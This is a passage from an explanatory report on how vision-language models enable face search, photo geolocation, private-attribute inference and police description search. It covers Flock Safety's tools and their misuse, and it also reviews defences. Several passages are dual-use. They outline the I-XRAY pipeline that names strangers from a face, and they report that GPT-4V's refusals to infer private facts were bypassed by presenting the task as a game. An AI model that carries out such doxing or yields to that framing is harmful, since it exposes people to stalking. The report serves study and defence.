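The figures in the table use the best threshold for each group, but a real system normally has one threshold for everyone. With a single threshold on RFW, FaceLLM's false match rate was nearly five times as high for the worst-off group as for the best-off group. Some models looked fairer only because their accuracy was close to chance for every group.

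### Searching a million faces

Most of these benchmarks compare two faces at a time, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. Identifying a stranger means comparing one face with everyone in a collection, and each comparison can produce a false match. With N people in the collection and a false match rate of f, the expected number of false matches is N × f.

A program that makes only one false match in 100,000 comparisons still produces about ten false candidates when it searches a million faces. If the right person is in the collection and the program finds them, about one candidate in eleven is right, but if the person isn't there, all of the candidates are wrong.

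| False match rate | 20 faces | 1 million faces | 1 billion faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0002 | 10 | 10,000 |

So the same program can be reliable in a family photo library and very unreliable in a national search. In a study of politicians on Instagram, the researchers' program became faster and more accurate when it compared each party's pictures only with that party's leading candidate.

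The middle row corresponds to Gemma 4's strictest setting in the test by Estrada-Real and colleagues. In a search of a million faces, it would return about 100 false candidates and miss the right person about one time in five. A search engine can show the closest match first, which helps when the right person is in the collection. A stricter threshold also removes false candidates but causes more misses.

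Vision-language models are also slow at this. A dedicated program can search an index of stored embeddings, but a chat model has to process both pictures again for every pair. Öztürk and colleagues needed about 20 days on one Nvidia H100 chip to test a single model on 10,000 sampled comparisons, though each could involve many pairs of pictures.

### Face search engines and I-XRAY

Companies have built large collections of faces from pictures on the web. Clearview AI has copied billions of these pictures and offers searches to police forces and other agencies. Several data-protection authorities have penalised it for this. PimEyes lets anyone upload a picture of a face, and returns pictures of similar faces with links to the pages where it found them. It doesn't supply a name, but the linked page often includes one, in a caption or a staff list.

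In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, used PimEyes in a demonstration called I-XRAY. It worked as follows:

1. A pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses streamed video to a computer, where a program picked out faces.
2. The program sent a face to PimEyes and got back links to web pages.
3. A language model went through the text of those pages and extracted a likely name, along with details such as a job.
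4. The program looked the name up in a commercial database of addresses and phone numbers.

In their video, the students walked up to strangers and greeted them by name. They did not release the code, and they published instructions on how people could remove themselves from the databases. A video of successes doesn't show how often the system failed or gave the wrong name.

The glasses had no part in the identification beyond taking the picture. A phone would have done as well, though people are more likely to notice someone pointing one at them. The language model could have been a patient person reading web pages. Without the face search engine, the system would have had no way to get from an unknown face to a page about its owner. PimEyes made the match, and the name came from whoever had written the page. (Meta has since worked on a feature of its own for recognising people through its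 glasses, called NameTag.)

### Do general models add anything?

The benchmarks mostly support the view that general models add little to face recognition. Anyone who wants to search a large collection will still do better with a dedicated program, as Radford and colleagues expected in 2021. A general model can name people from memory without stored faces, but only a limited set of them, and a user cannot easily tell a remembered name from a wrong guess.

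The opposite view is that general models make face recognition easy to use, and I-XRAY is the best argument for it. Before language models, someone with PimEyes results had to open the links, decide which pages were about the same person and look for the name, which might take ten minutes for one stranger. A program can do this automatically for everyone in a railway carriage. An assistant that can call outside services would also spare the user the programming that the two students did.

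The two views are compatible, because one is about accuracy and the other about effort. The language model saves about ten minutes of reading, which matters little to a stalker with a photo of one woman but a lot to someone who wants to identify passers-by all day. Neither can do without the search engine, and training an assistant not to recall names doesn't stop it from giving a name that it finds on a web page.

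Ease of use can also make a false match more convincing. Estrada-Real and colleagues prompted their models to explain each score, hoping this would help people check the results. Gemma 4 gave one pair of pictures a score of 0.92 out of 1, with the explanation that the eyes, nose and mouth were nearly identical and the two were probably the same person. The description was specific and fitted the pictures, but they showed different people.

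## What can they work out from a photograph without a name?

A photograph can show where someone lives even if nobody can tell who took it. Phones often store coordinates in the picture file, but even if these are deleted, someone may still be able to work out the location from the picture itself. Anyone can upload a photo to a vision-language model and ask where it was taken. The same models can also guess a person's age or income from the things in their room.

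### From clues to a place

Earlier geolocation programs usually worked in a single step. Some divided the globe into cells and chose the most likely cell for each picture. GeoCLIP, from 2023, works like a matching model, except that it compares a picture's embedding with the embeddings of places.

Vision-language models can work out where a photograph was taken by combining several clues, each of which might fit many places. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) showed OpenAI's o3 a picture of a church with a stainless-steel cross. The model identified it as Dushu Lake Christian Church in the Chinese city of Suzhou. When the researchers covered the cross, o3 identified only the city, using the broad water and the skyline.

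Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, found the same pattern in photos from around the world. Terrain, plants and building density mostly narrowed down the region, while small local details gave the exact spot. Luo and colleagues sorted the clues behind 596 answers into 102 categories. Building styles, plants, light, number plates, street signs and rubbish collection were among the most common.

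A revealing detail may be too small for the model to read at first. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, therefore let GPT-4V choose three parts of a picture to enlarge before it answered again. In their example, enlarging a sheet of paper in a kitchen shows that it is a Colorado tax form. Zooming in raised the share of homes the model located precisely, usually to the right city or state, from 58% to 65%.

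### How close the answers get

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) says the model usually couldn't narrow down a photograph's location beyond the city, which made it hard to find someone's exact location with the model alone. By 2025 this was no longer true for a fair share of pictures.

Luo and colleagues took 500 photos with iPhones in six areas of California. The photos included staged selfies and pictures of private homes. The researchers asked each model for an address and also gave the task to 268 people without geolocation experience.

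| | Photos answered | Median error, answered photos | Within 564 m, all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 99% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open weights) | 89% | 30.9 km | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |

GPT-4o's median error is lowest only because it answered so few photos, presumably the easiest ones. The last column is a fairer comparison because it counts every photo. Its distance limit comes from the definition of precise location in California's privacy law. A circle of that radius covers one square kilometre, which can hold hundreds of homes in a suburb. A stalker would still have to find the right house, perhaps by looking through street-level pictures online. On average, the models got within the limit 11 percentage points less often for homes than for selfies in public places.

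California is a small part of the world, so a model that recognises it has already narrowed down the location considerably. Shi and colleagues collected 525 ordinary outdoor photos from six world regions and removed famous landmarks, partly by using CLIP to score how much each picture looked like one. Their method has the model list the clues before it narrows down the place. With it, Gemini 3 Flash got within 25 km, roughly the scale of a city, for 58% of the photos and within 1 km, roughly a neighbourhood, for 26%, at a cost of about 17 cents per photo.

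The newest comparison with experts uses GeoGuessr, a game in which players see a street-level panorama and guess where it is. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the game's 2023 and 2024 world finals. A guess that is d kilometres off earns

$$S(d) = 5000\,e^{-10d/14917}$$

points, so a perfect guess earns 5,000. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, which corresponds to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or 70 km. The conditions differed, though. The finalists had one minute and a map, while the models could take up to 40 steps but had no map. Claude Opus 4.8 did better when it could turn and zoom but not walk along the street, with a score equivalent to about 110 km.

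Many of the low scores came from models that gave no answer. Across all 23 models, nearly half of the attempts at championship rounds scored zero, mostly because the model declined to guess or ran out of steps. On a separate set of 80 locations, GPT-5.2 averaged 1,243 points overall but 4,324 on the locations where it guessed.

Most people are much worse at locating photographs than the finalists. In *GeoAgent* (2026), six volunteers, all beginner or intermediate players, had average errors between 1,720 and 3,751 km, and leading models did better. This may be the more relevant comparison for privacy, because people who might misuse a photograph, such as an angry former partner, are seldom expert GeoGuessr players.

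### What tools add

Web search can help a great deal in working out where a photograph was taken. Luo and colleagues tested o3 with and without its tools on only 50 street scenes from across the United States. With the tools, the median error fell from 6.4 km to 1.1 km, and the number of scenes placed within 564 metres rose from 8 (16%) to 17 (34%).

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEO-Detective*, got a smaller benefit from a more elaborate system. They built an agent around o3 and tested it on 1,000 photos, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. It works in four stages:

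1. It looks for clues and scores how easy the picture is. The score starts at 50, gains 30 for a landmark and up to 20 for readable text, and loses 10 if the picture was taken indoors.
2. It chooses its tools. It may ask the model directly, reuse a prompt that suited similar pictures, crop out signs and buildings, or run a reverse image search, which finds web pages with similar pictures.
3. It combines the results into a country, region and city.
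4. If the answer is incomplete or poorly supported, it tries another tool.

On the 349 photos rated difficult, the agent cut the share of "unknown" answers from 46% to 23%, but raised the share with the right country only from 35.5% to 40.1%. It answered about 81 more photos and got 16 more countries right. Over all 1,000 photos, it raised the share with the right city from about 28% to 30%. Reverse image search helped with some difficult photos, but it also led the model to places that only looked similar.

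Mao and colleagues also got mixed results from web search, which raised the championship scores of 7 of 13 models. Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its score because it stopped declining to answer, while Gemini 3.5 Flash used its steps on searching and scored zero in every round.

### Age, income and other private facts

Tömekçe and colleagues also studied what a photo reveals about the person who posted it. They collected photos from Reddit, mostly without people in them, and wrote down what they could infer about each person. They kept an inference only if it agreed with the person's last 100 comments. This gave them 554 labels for eight attributes.

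GPT-4V matched 77.6% of the labels. It was right about sex in 94.5% of cases, occupation in 77.4%, age range in 74.4% and income bracket in 46.3%. For example, it inferred that the resident of a dormitory room was probably from Wisconsin because a football team's logo was on the wall. It refused more than half of the questions when the researchers asked plainly, but hardly any when they presented the task as a game.

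The test contained only facts that a person had already inferred from the photo, and some of those inferences may have been wrong, so these figures don't show that a model can tell most people's age from a picture of their desk. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Labelling the collection took the researchers about 40 hours, worth $1,400, whereas GPT-4V processed it in five minutes for $12. At that price, somebody could analyse photos of thousands of strangers' kitchens, even though hardly anyone would pay an investigator to study one.

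Tömekçe and colleagues left out race and mental health for ethical reasons. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) extends the method to many photos of the same person and to more sensitive traits, including health conditions. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) tested models and human participants on invented social media posts. Every model was more accurate than the participants on average over 12 attributes. For occupation, Gemini scored 92 and the participants scored 55.

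The newest follow-up looks at how small clues add up over several posts. A picture of a snack shop reveals little, but together with a delivery notice and a station on the way home, it may show where someone lives. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What Your Posts Reveal*, created 50 fictional users with ten posts each and planted clues to 781 private facts. They scored a system's guesses by

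$$\text{PES} = \frac{\sum_j g_j s_j}{\sum_j s_j}$$

where $g_j$ runs from 0 for a wrong guess about fact j to 1 for a fully precise one, and $s_j$ is the fact's sensitivity from 1 to 5. Suppose a system guesses a home address (sensitivity 5) only to the city, for which it gets 0.4, and a hobby (sensitivity 1) exactly. It scores (0.4×5 + 1×1)/6 = 0.5.

The researchers' agent, Argus, forms a guess, looks for support in other posts or on the web, and discards guesses that the evidence doesn't support. It scored 0.55, compared with 0.44 for the best alternative. It gained most on facts that nobody could infer from a single post, which made up 63% of the total. That share reflects how the researchers designed the test, so it doesn't measure how much real users reveal. A language model also wrote the users' profiles and posts, so the clues may be tidier than those in real posts.

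### When a location answer does harm

Journalists use geolocation to check whether a video shows the place named in its caption. Rescuers could use it to find a flooded street when the person who sent the photo can't give an address, and a family might use it to search for a missing person when they have only a last picture. The tests above used holiday snaps, staged selfies and street scenes, so they don't measure how well models would do on such pictures.

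A journalist should be especially careful about telling the model where a picture is supposed to be from. *GeoContext* (2026) gave models a nearby location as a hint. At sites with few readable clues, the models tended to repeat it, so a hint that was 2 km off typically led to an answer 2 km off. Readable clues reduced the error, and when the hint was 3 to 6 km off, the answer was off by about a quarter of that distance. Models' explanations can also fall short, which matters because an editor who has to defend a story needs the evidence for a location as much as the coordinates. For *GeoRC* (2026), champion players wrote down the evidence for their guesses, and even the best model tested, GPT-4.1, explained its answers less well than they did.

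The harm depends partly on how precise the location is and partly on what the picture shows. Knowing the right country is often enough to expose a false caption, but it is of little use to a stalker. Luo and colleagues distinguish a selfie in a public place, which reveals where someone was, from a picture of a home, which reveals where they can be found again. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in 2019, a man used selfies a Japanese pop singer had posted to work out where she lived, and then assaulted her. Models of this kind did not yet exist, and one would have reduced the time and patience he needed.

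*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) builds on contextual integrity, the theory that sharing information is right or wrong only in relation to its context. Under its approach, a model could name a landmark exactly but would be vaguer about a private house. This is a sensible default, but a picture shows only part of the context, and the model can't tell from it who is asking or why. Naming the famous fountain behind a woman who has just left a violent partner could endanger her, and a rescue team could need the exact location of a house.

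### Altering a picture before posting it

People can protect a photo by changing the clues in it before they post it, but cropping isn't reliable. When Mao and colleagues cut away half of every view, Claude Opus 4.8 kept 98% of its score, although most models lost more. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, a visible notice forbidding geolocation raised o3's share of "unknown" answers from 33% to 94%. But the notice spoils the picture, it works only if the model follows it, and anyone can crop it out.

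GeoShield adds faint noise to the parts of a picture that reveal the location, which is meant to confuse models without bothering people. GeoCloak (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mainly edits the clues themselves, though it can also add noise. One of the paper's pictures contains a small floor sign in Khmer script, which is enough to place the picture in Cambodia. GeoCloak has a model find such details, changes them, checks that the main objects still look the same, and repeats the process until the model gets the location wrong.

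| Protection | City found, all tests | City found, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Picture quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 51.3% | – |
| M-Attack (noise) | 24.5% | 37.3% | 2.63 |
| GeoShield (noise) | 19.7% | 33.2% | 2.53 |
| GeoCloak | 9.9% | 13.8% | 4.43 |

The figures for M-Attack and GeoShield come from a competing method's paper, so they may understate how well either works. GeoCloak's protection carried over to other models. Edits it made using Gemini 2.5 Pro still worked against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. At its strongest setting, GeoCloak typically takes 8.3 minutes and costs 32 cents per photo. An album of 100 photos would cost $32 and take about 14 hours if processed one at a time. The owner must also supply the photo's true location, and both go to an AI company unless the owner runs an open model.

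Shi and colleagues went further with GeoShift, which edits the location clues in a photo so that they point to a plausible but false place. The share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km of the true location fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the share for GPT-5-mini fell from 17.0% to 2.5%. However, an altered photo may later mislead people who use it as evidence, such as journalists.

Wang and colleagues keep the scene but change the picture more subtly. They use a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step, and adjust its internal version of the photo until GeoCLIP misplaces it. The result still looks much the same to people. Earlier noise methods often worked badly on models they had not been designed against, which the researchers attribute partly to developing the noise on general matching models instead of one trained on places. Their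 own altered pictures also misled five commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which placed fewer than 5% of them within 1 km of the true location.

None of these methods helps with photos that are already online or that a friend posts. An altered photo may also stay online for years, so someone can try again with every new model.

### Making a model answer less precisely

Chen and colleagues change the model rather than the picture. They use three levels of location detail: at most a rough region, a country or city, and an exact place. People had labelled each picture in a set with the level that suited it.

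Once the model has processed the picture and the question, its internal state is a long list of numbers, h. From the labelled examples, the researchers found a direction, a, along which this state tends to shift as pictures become more private. They compute

$$u = (h - \bar h)\cdot a$$

where $\bar h$ is the average state. A high u calls for the vaguest answer, a low u allows an exact one, and two thresholds separate the three levels. While the model writes its answer, the program adds a second list of numbers to the state, which pushes the wording towards less or more detail. For the middle level, it adds nothing.

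On Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, this raised the share of answers with the right level of detail from 47.3% to 58.5%. Overly precise answers fell from 43.6% to 30.7%, while overly vague ones rose from 9.1% to 10.8%. The share with the right level of detail was only 48.8% with written privacy instructions, and 64.2% with ordinary extra training. The extra training also cut overly precise answers to 13.2%, but left 22.6% of answers too vague.

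The method also worked on other open models, but each model needs its own directions and thresholds. It protects people only where the company running the model has installed it. Someone who downloads an open model can leave the method out, whereas an altered photo stays altered whichever model they use.

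## How are written descriptions used to find people in camera footage?

People can edit a photo before they post it, but they have no such control over what a street camera records. Police and security staff can now search that footage by typing a description, such as "man in a blue shirt and a cowboy hat". This is description search, and it works much like a search in a photo library, with some extra steps for video:

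1. A detection program finds the people and vehicles in the video and cuts them out. It usually follows each one from frame to frame and keeps only a few good pictures, because a camera can record 25 nearly identical frames a second.
2. An image encoder turns each cut-out into an embedding, which the system stores with the time and the camera's location.
3. An officer types a description. The text encoder embeds it, and the system ranks the stored cut-outs by similarity. The officer can limit the search to certain cameras or hours.
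4. The officer looks through the top results and plays the video around any that seem right.
5. To get an alert, the officer saves the description. The system compares every new cut-out with it and notifies the officer when the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The first step, cutting each person out of the image, makes the rest much easier because an embedding of the cut-out describes that person. A pedestrian in the corner of a street scene hardly affects an embedding of the whole image.

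Alerts are harder to get right than searches. The home camera program Frigate doesn't offer them for typed descriptions because no threshold reliably separates right matches from wrong ones. Flock Safety, an American company that supplies cameras to police, does offer them. The product page for its description search, *Flock FreeForm*, advertises notifications of "potentially relevant matches", which staff then have to assess.

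### How often the right person comes first

Researchers call this task text-based person search. Their most common test is CUHK-PEDES, a collection of 40,206 pictures of 13,003 people with two written descriptions per picture, according to *DiCo* (2026). Researchers train the systems on most of the pictures and set aside 3,074 for the test. The usual score, called Rank-1, is the share of descriptions for which the top-ranked picture shows the right person.

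Recent systems rank the right person first for about 77% to 81% of descriptions. *GEA* (2025) has the highest score, 80.56%. Its system generates pictures from the description and uses them to help with the comparison. *CONQUER* (2026) starts from CLIP's encoders, adds a vision-language model to improve the query, and reaches 77.13%. An officer who checks more of the results is more likely to find the right person. In *Harnessing Weak Pair Uncertainty for Text-based Person Search* (2026), the right person came first for 77.88% of descriptions and was among the first ten results for 94.57%.

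Scores are lower on collections other than CUHK-PEDES. The system in *ROGLE* (2026) got 76.93% on CUHK-PEDES, 66.97% on ICFG-PEDES and 65.20% on RSTPReid. ICFG-PEDES has more than six times as many test pictures as CUHK-PEDES, so more people in it are likely to look alike. Follow-up questions raised the Rank-1 score of *FitPro* (2025) on CUHK-PEDES from 78.40% to more than 92%, but a witness who saw someone for five seconds may not be able to answer questions about details such as shoes.

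A police search is harder than these tests in several ways. Annotators wrote the descriptions while looking at the pictures, whereas a witness relies on memory. The test collection always includes the right person, but a suspect may never have passed a camera. A city's cameras also record far more people than the thousand or so in the CUHK-PEDES test. But an officer often knows roughly where and when to look, which can rule out most of the wrong candidates before the ranking starts.

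### CLIP's camera test in 2021

When Radford and colleagues introduced CLIP, they tested it on 515 images from 12 surveillance videos. They wrote at least six captions for each image, and CLIP chose the correct one 91.8% of the time. Then they added a caption that was nearly correct, such as "parking lot with red car" for an image of a parking lot with a white car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the added caption 40.7% of the time.

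In another test, CLIP chose almost at random between two captions that differed in a small detail, such as whether someone was standing in the corner.

In 2021, CLIP could tell a car park from a campus, but it was poor at recognising the details that distinguish one person from another. The person-search systems above do much better, partly because they train on pictures of people with detailed descriptions, and partly because the people have already been cropped from the footage. The results aren't directly comparable, since choosing among six captions is a different task from ranking 3,074 pictures.

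### Searching for a "suspicious person"

A user can also type words that judge people instead of describing them. Radford and colleagues' label test on 10,000 faces gives some idea of what happens then. The crime-related labels were "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person", and the animal labels were "animal" and the names of three apes. The share of faces that got such a label varied widely between the dataset's racial categories:

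| Group | Crime-related label | Animal label |
|---|---|---|
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

CLIP gave crime-related labels to 16.5% of men and 9.8% of women. It gave them to about 18% of people aged 20 or under, about 12% of those between 20 and 60, and none over 70. It gave crime-related labels most often to White faces and animal labels most often to Black faces. A face doesn't show whether someone is a thief, and none of the labels had any basis.

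Adding the label "child" sharply reduced these errors for children aged three to nine. It also halved them for those aged 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, but hardly changed the rate for people in their twenties, which fell from 16.3% to 15.0%.

A search uses the same similarity scores, but without a list of labels. If an officer types "suspicious person", someone in the footage will rank first, and who that is depends on the kind of pictures that appeared with those words in the training data. Neutral words can also produce skewed results. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes an earlier test in which about 64% of the pictures returned for queries that didn't mention gender were of men, though this figure is hard to interpret without knowing the share of men in the whole collection.

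### From 20,000 people to two

A few ordinary traits can be enough to single someone out. Suppose 20,000 people pass a town's cameras in a day. If 5% wear a red jacket, that leaves 1,000 people. If 10% of those carry a rucksack, 100 remain, and if 2% of those use a walking stick, two remain:

$$n = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 = 20{,}000 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 \times 0.02 = 2$$

This calculation assumes that the traits are independent, so that people in red jackets are no more or less likely than anyone else to carry a rucksack. But many traits go together. If 2% of the 20,000 people wear an orange vest and 2% wear a hard hat, the formula gives eight people with both. If nine in ten people with hard hats also wear vests, the actual number is 360.

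The calculation also assumes that the system makes no mistakes. If it wrongly accepts one person in 100, it adds about 200 people to the two who fit. An alert would go off for all of them, while a ranking should put the true matches near the top.

Finding the right person in the footage doesn't reveal their name, but an officer can follow them from camera to camera to a front door, or to a car whose number plate can be traced to its owner. Someone who changes their jacket can drop out of the results, while a stored face can remain useful for years. Tattoos and distinctive walking aids are useful for longer than clothing.

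### What Flock Safety's tools do

Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, is best known for cameras that photograph passing vehicles and record their number plates. Rankin and Lauer report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (2026) that thousands of police agencies in 49 states can search and share its data. In August 2025 the company announced it would add plain-language search to its police products. Privacy advocates called the update "abominable", according to Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025).

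In July 2026, 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* showed that police had used Flock's FreeForm search to look for people at least hundreds of times, with queries such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras at once. Some queries mentioned the person's race or signs of their political views.

In August, WIRED reported on OS Investigate, a tool Flock was testing with a small group of police agencies. WIRED's reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages, so they saw its forms and prompts but not the checks on Flock's servers. According to The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people*, the tool can combine vehicle scans with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. One prompt finds vehicles that visited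 three or more shops in three days. Fourteen prompts can start without a plate, name or physical description. Gizmodo's *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* reports 69 ready-made prompts, all of which officers can edit. Flock didn't dispute the features, but said they might change before any wider release.

In September, WIRED reconstructed more of the interface and found a watch list for descriptions. An officer can mark part of a city and set up a continuous search of its video cameras for someone who fits a description such as "person wearing scrubs", according to TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered*. Near a hospital, that description might match many people and trigger alerts throughout the day.

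These tools raise different problems, because only some of them match words with pictures:

| Tool | What the officer enters | Main data | Matches words with pictures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate search | A number plate | Plate readers | No |
| FreeForm for vehicles | A vehicle's appearance | Plate readers and video cameras | Yes |
| FreeForm for people | A person's appearance | Video cameras | Yes |
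| Description watch list | A person's appearance and an area | Video cameras | Yes |
| OS Investigate | Often a place, a period and a pattern of movement | Vehicle scans and other records | Not for the movement patterns |

Thomas (2026), writing for Flock in *Understanding Flock's Testing and Development Program*, says the company's plate readers never allow searches for people. TechRadar's account of the interface is consistent with this. The distinction between plate readers and video cameras may matter less in future, since Flock has also announced live feeds and 15-second clips from its plate readers (Stanley, 2025, *Flock's Aggressive Expansions Go Far Beyond Simple Driver Surveillance*).

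Most of the documented misuse involves license plates. The Washington Post found at least 50 law-enforcement officials accused of or charged with misusing plate-reading technology, and 46 of the cases involved Flock cameras. Many had tracked current or former partners. One Florida officer looked up his ex-girlfriend's plate at least 69 times and her mother's at least 24 times, according to 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*. These cases show that some officers will use a police database for private reasons, though not that officers have misused description search. FreeForm would let such an officer look for someone on foot.

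### Are searches by race blocked?

Reports seem to conflict on whether users can search footage by race. 404 Media found searches that mentioned race, and *Surprise, Surprise* (Chemello, 2026) gives an example that begins "white woman wearing grey shirt". But TechRadar reports that Flock blocks some terms related to race, ethnicity and religion.

This may be partly because the filter covers only some words. Thomas writes that racial slurs and people's names return no results, and that searches touching on freedom of speech, religion or assembly trigger a warning and go to a superior for review if the officer continues. Ordinary words for race aren't on his list. He is also inconsistent about religious symbols, which he includes among the searches that should return nothing. Blocking ordinary words would be awkward because "black" and "white" are also colours, and a crude filter that stopped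 "white woman" would also stop a search for a black and white hat.

A logged search may also have returned no results. When a Flock employee demonstrated the filter in Dunwoody, Georgia, by searching for "Star of David", the filter blocked the search, but the log still recorded it. Flock may also have added terms to the filter between the searches that 404 Media saw and WIRED's reconstruction in September. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation applies to which searches, but a log with the date, query and number of results for each search would.

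In *Are Flock Products Discriminatory?* (2026), Flock Safety says that its products don't identify race, but its argument concerns plate readers, which can't search for people. EFF, a digital-rights group, found hundreds of searches between June 2024 and October 2025 that used terms for Roma people, some of them slurs. The two claims can be reconciled because those were plate searches, in which officers typed the terms as the reason for searching. A filter on picture descriptions would not have affected them.

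Blocking words for race or religion can't fully prevent searches by those traits. Someone could instead describe clothing that mostly one group wears. Even if a description seems neutral, the model that matches it to footage may associate it with one group more than another.

### When watching people becomes cheap

Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), argues that the main protection against constant surveillance has been its cost. Cities could post officers on every block to write down what each passer-by wears and carries, but nobody wants to pay for that. Cameras alone didn't remove this limit, because somebody still had to watch the video.

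According to Stanley, vision-language models weaken the limit in three ways. They recognise many more things than older video software, they are cheap enough for small companies to build into their products, and people can use them by typing ordinary sentences, such as "alert me if a Black man enters the neighborhood".

Stanley estimates that having a model such as Google's Gemini analyse video costs roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, analysing one camera's footage around the clock costs about $876 a year, while paying a person $20 an hour to watch it would cost about $175,000. A system that stores embeddings may cost even less than the model.

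Stanley raises concerns about both unreliable and accurate models. Models that make mistakes may lead to false accusations if people trust them anyway, while very accurate ones would let police and employers enforce many more rules by camera.

Flock's own advertising supports the point about effort. It quotes an Elk Grove police department operator who sometimes had to look through 6,000 results to find a car and says FreeForm can bring up three cars with one click. Flock presents this as time saved on an investigation, while Stanley sees the time searches used to take as part of what kept police from searching for more people.

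It is less clear how much more police will search for people as searching gets easier. Hundreds of logged searches are few for a network used by thousands of agencies, though the logs are incomplete and not every agency has video cameras with FreeForm. Some residents also object that their towns never agreed to this use. *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, beSpacific's extract from 404 Media's article, quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology calling it a "bait-and-switch" because police had presented the cameras as a way to find stolen cars and missing children.

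### The case for the tools

Police and vendors first cite solved cases. *From missing children to homicide suspects* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Flock launched a searchable collection of more than 3,000 cases in which its technology helped police locate suspects, recover vehicles or find missing people. Flock also says its partnership with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children has helped resolve over 100 missing-child cases.

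These outcomes are valuable if the technology helped bring them about. But the company chose the cases, and a list of successes doesn't show how many searches failed or how many cases police would have solved anyway. The missing-children figure concerns plate readers, as does Flock's figure of a 41% fall in car thefts in San Francisco in one year, a fall that may also have had other causes.

Flock also argues that its plate readers make policing fairer. Without them, officers might stop every white Ford after a witness mentions one, and such stops have fallen disproportionately on Black and Brown communities, whereas a plate alert picks out one car. This argument doesn't apply to FreeForm, which searches by the kind of general description that Flock criticises. Officers can look at the pictures before they stop anyone, but a picture that fits a description such as "man in a black and white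 hat" may still show the wrong man.

Vendors stress that the search doesn't use face recognition, so there is no risk of a false face match and no need for a stored collection of faces. But police can still use the search to find or follow a particular person, as the calculation with 20,000 people shows.

### Do the query logs catch misuse?

Flock records every search, which could deter misuse and help uncover it. In August 2026 police in Savannah, Georgia, dismissed six employees accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an outside officer use the city's cameras. The department said it had learned of the misuse through Flock's voluntary audit tool. An officer in Dunwoody, which is one of Flock's testing partners, praised the tool, saying that no other system had ever notified his department of bias, according to Police Magazine.

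That month Flock announced that all police customers would have to use the audit tool by 1 January 2027. The system will lock out users whose searches look abnormal until someone has reviewed the searches. Officers will have to attach a case code to each search except in emergencies, when the system will flag the search for review. Flock is also cutting the standard storage period from 30 days to seven, which limits how far back anyone can search.

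In *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026), the ACLU calls the shorter storage period a possible improvement but doubts the other updates. When Flock tried to block improper searches in 2025 by checking the stated reason, officers found they could get past the check by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". The audit tool has caught some officers, but nobody knows how many misuse the system, so it could be catching 95% of them or 5%. The ACLU wants an independent evaluation.

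EFF's findings suggest that agencies don't always read their logs closely, since apparently none had flagged the searches that used terms for Roma people. Outsiders may now find the logs harder to check. Flock has sharply reduced the information in logs released through public-records requests, according to 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error*. The website HaveIBeenFlocked publishes these logs, and Flock says the site's disclosures endanger officers and the public.

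### What outsiders have measured

Independent evidence is stronger on misuse than on benefits. The Washington Post's count and the search logs come from outside the company, but they establish only the minimum extent of misuse, and the count concerns license plates. The logs of description searches record what officers typed, but not whether officers found the right person or stopped the wrong one.

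Stanley cites a test by IPVM, a firm that analyses the surveillance industry, in which one company's new search product gave some "incredibly impressive" results and some "incredibly bad" ones. Flock's interface carries a warning that its AI can make mistakes, but TechRadar notes that an officer has no real way of judging how inaccurate the results are. The Rank-1 scores of research systems can't show how accurate a product is, because the product may use a different model on much worse pictures.

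To measure the benefit, researchers would have to compare similar police departments with and without the tool, counting both solved cases and mistaken stops. They would also have to separate the effect of description search from that of the plate readers that most departments bought first. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, is working on a study related to Flock. He told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with police experience could have foreseen officers' private "curiosity searches", because older police databases had the same problem.

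## How did harmful images become searchable by text?

In 2021 a nonprofit called LAION released about 400 million pictures from all over the web as open training data for models like CLIP. It also put a text search page online so that researchers could look through the pictures. Anyone could use the page, and some ordinary words for women brought up pornography and pictures of rape.

### How LAION collected the pictures

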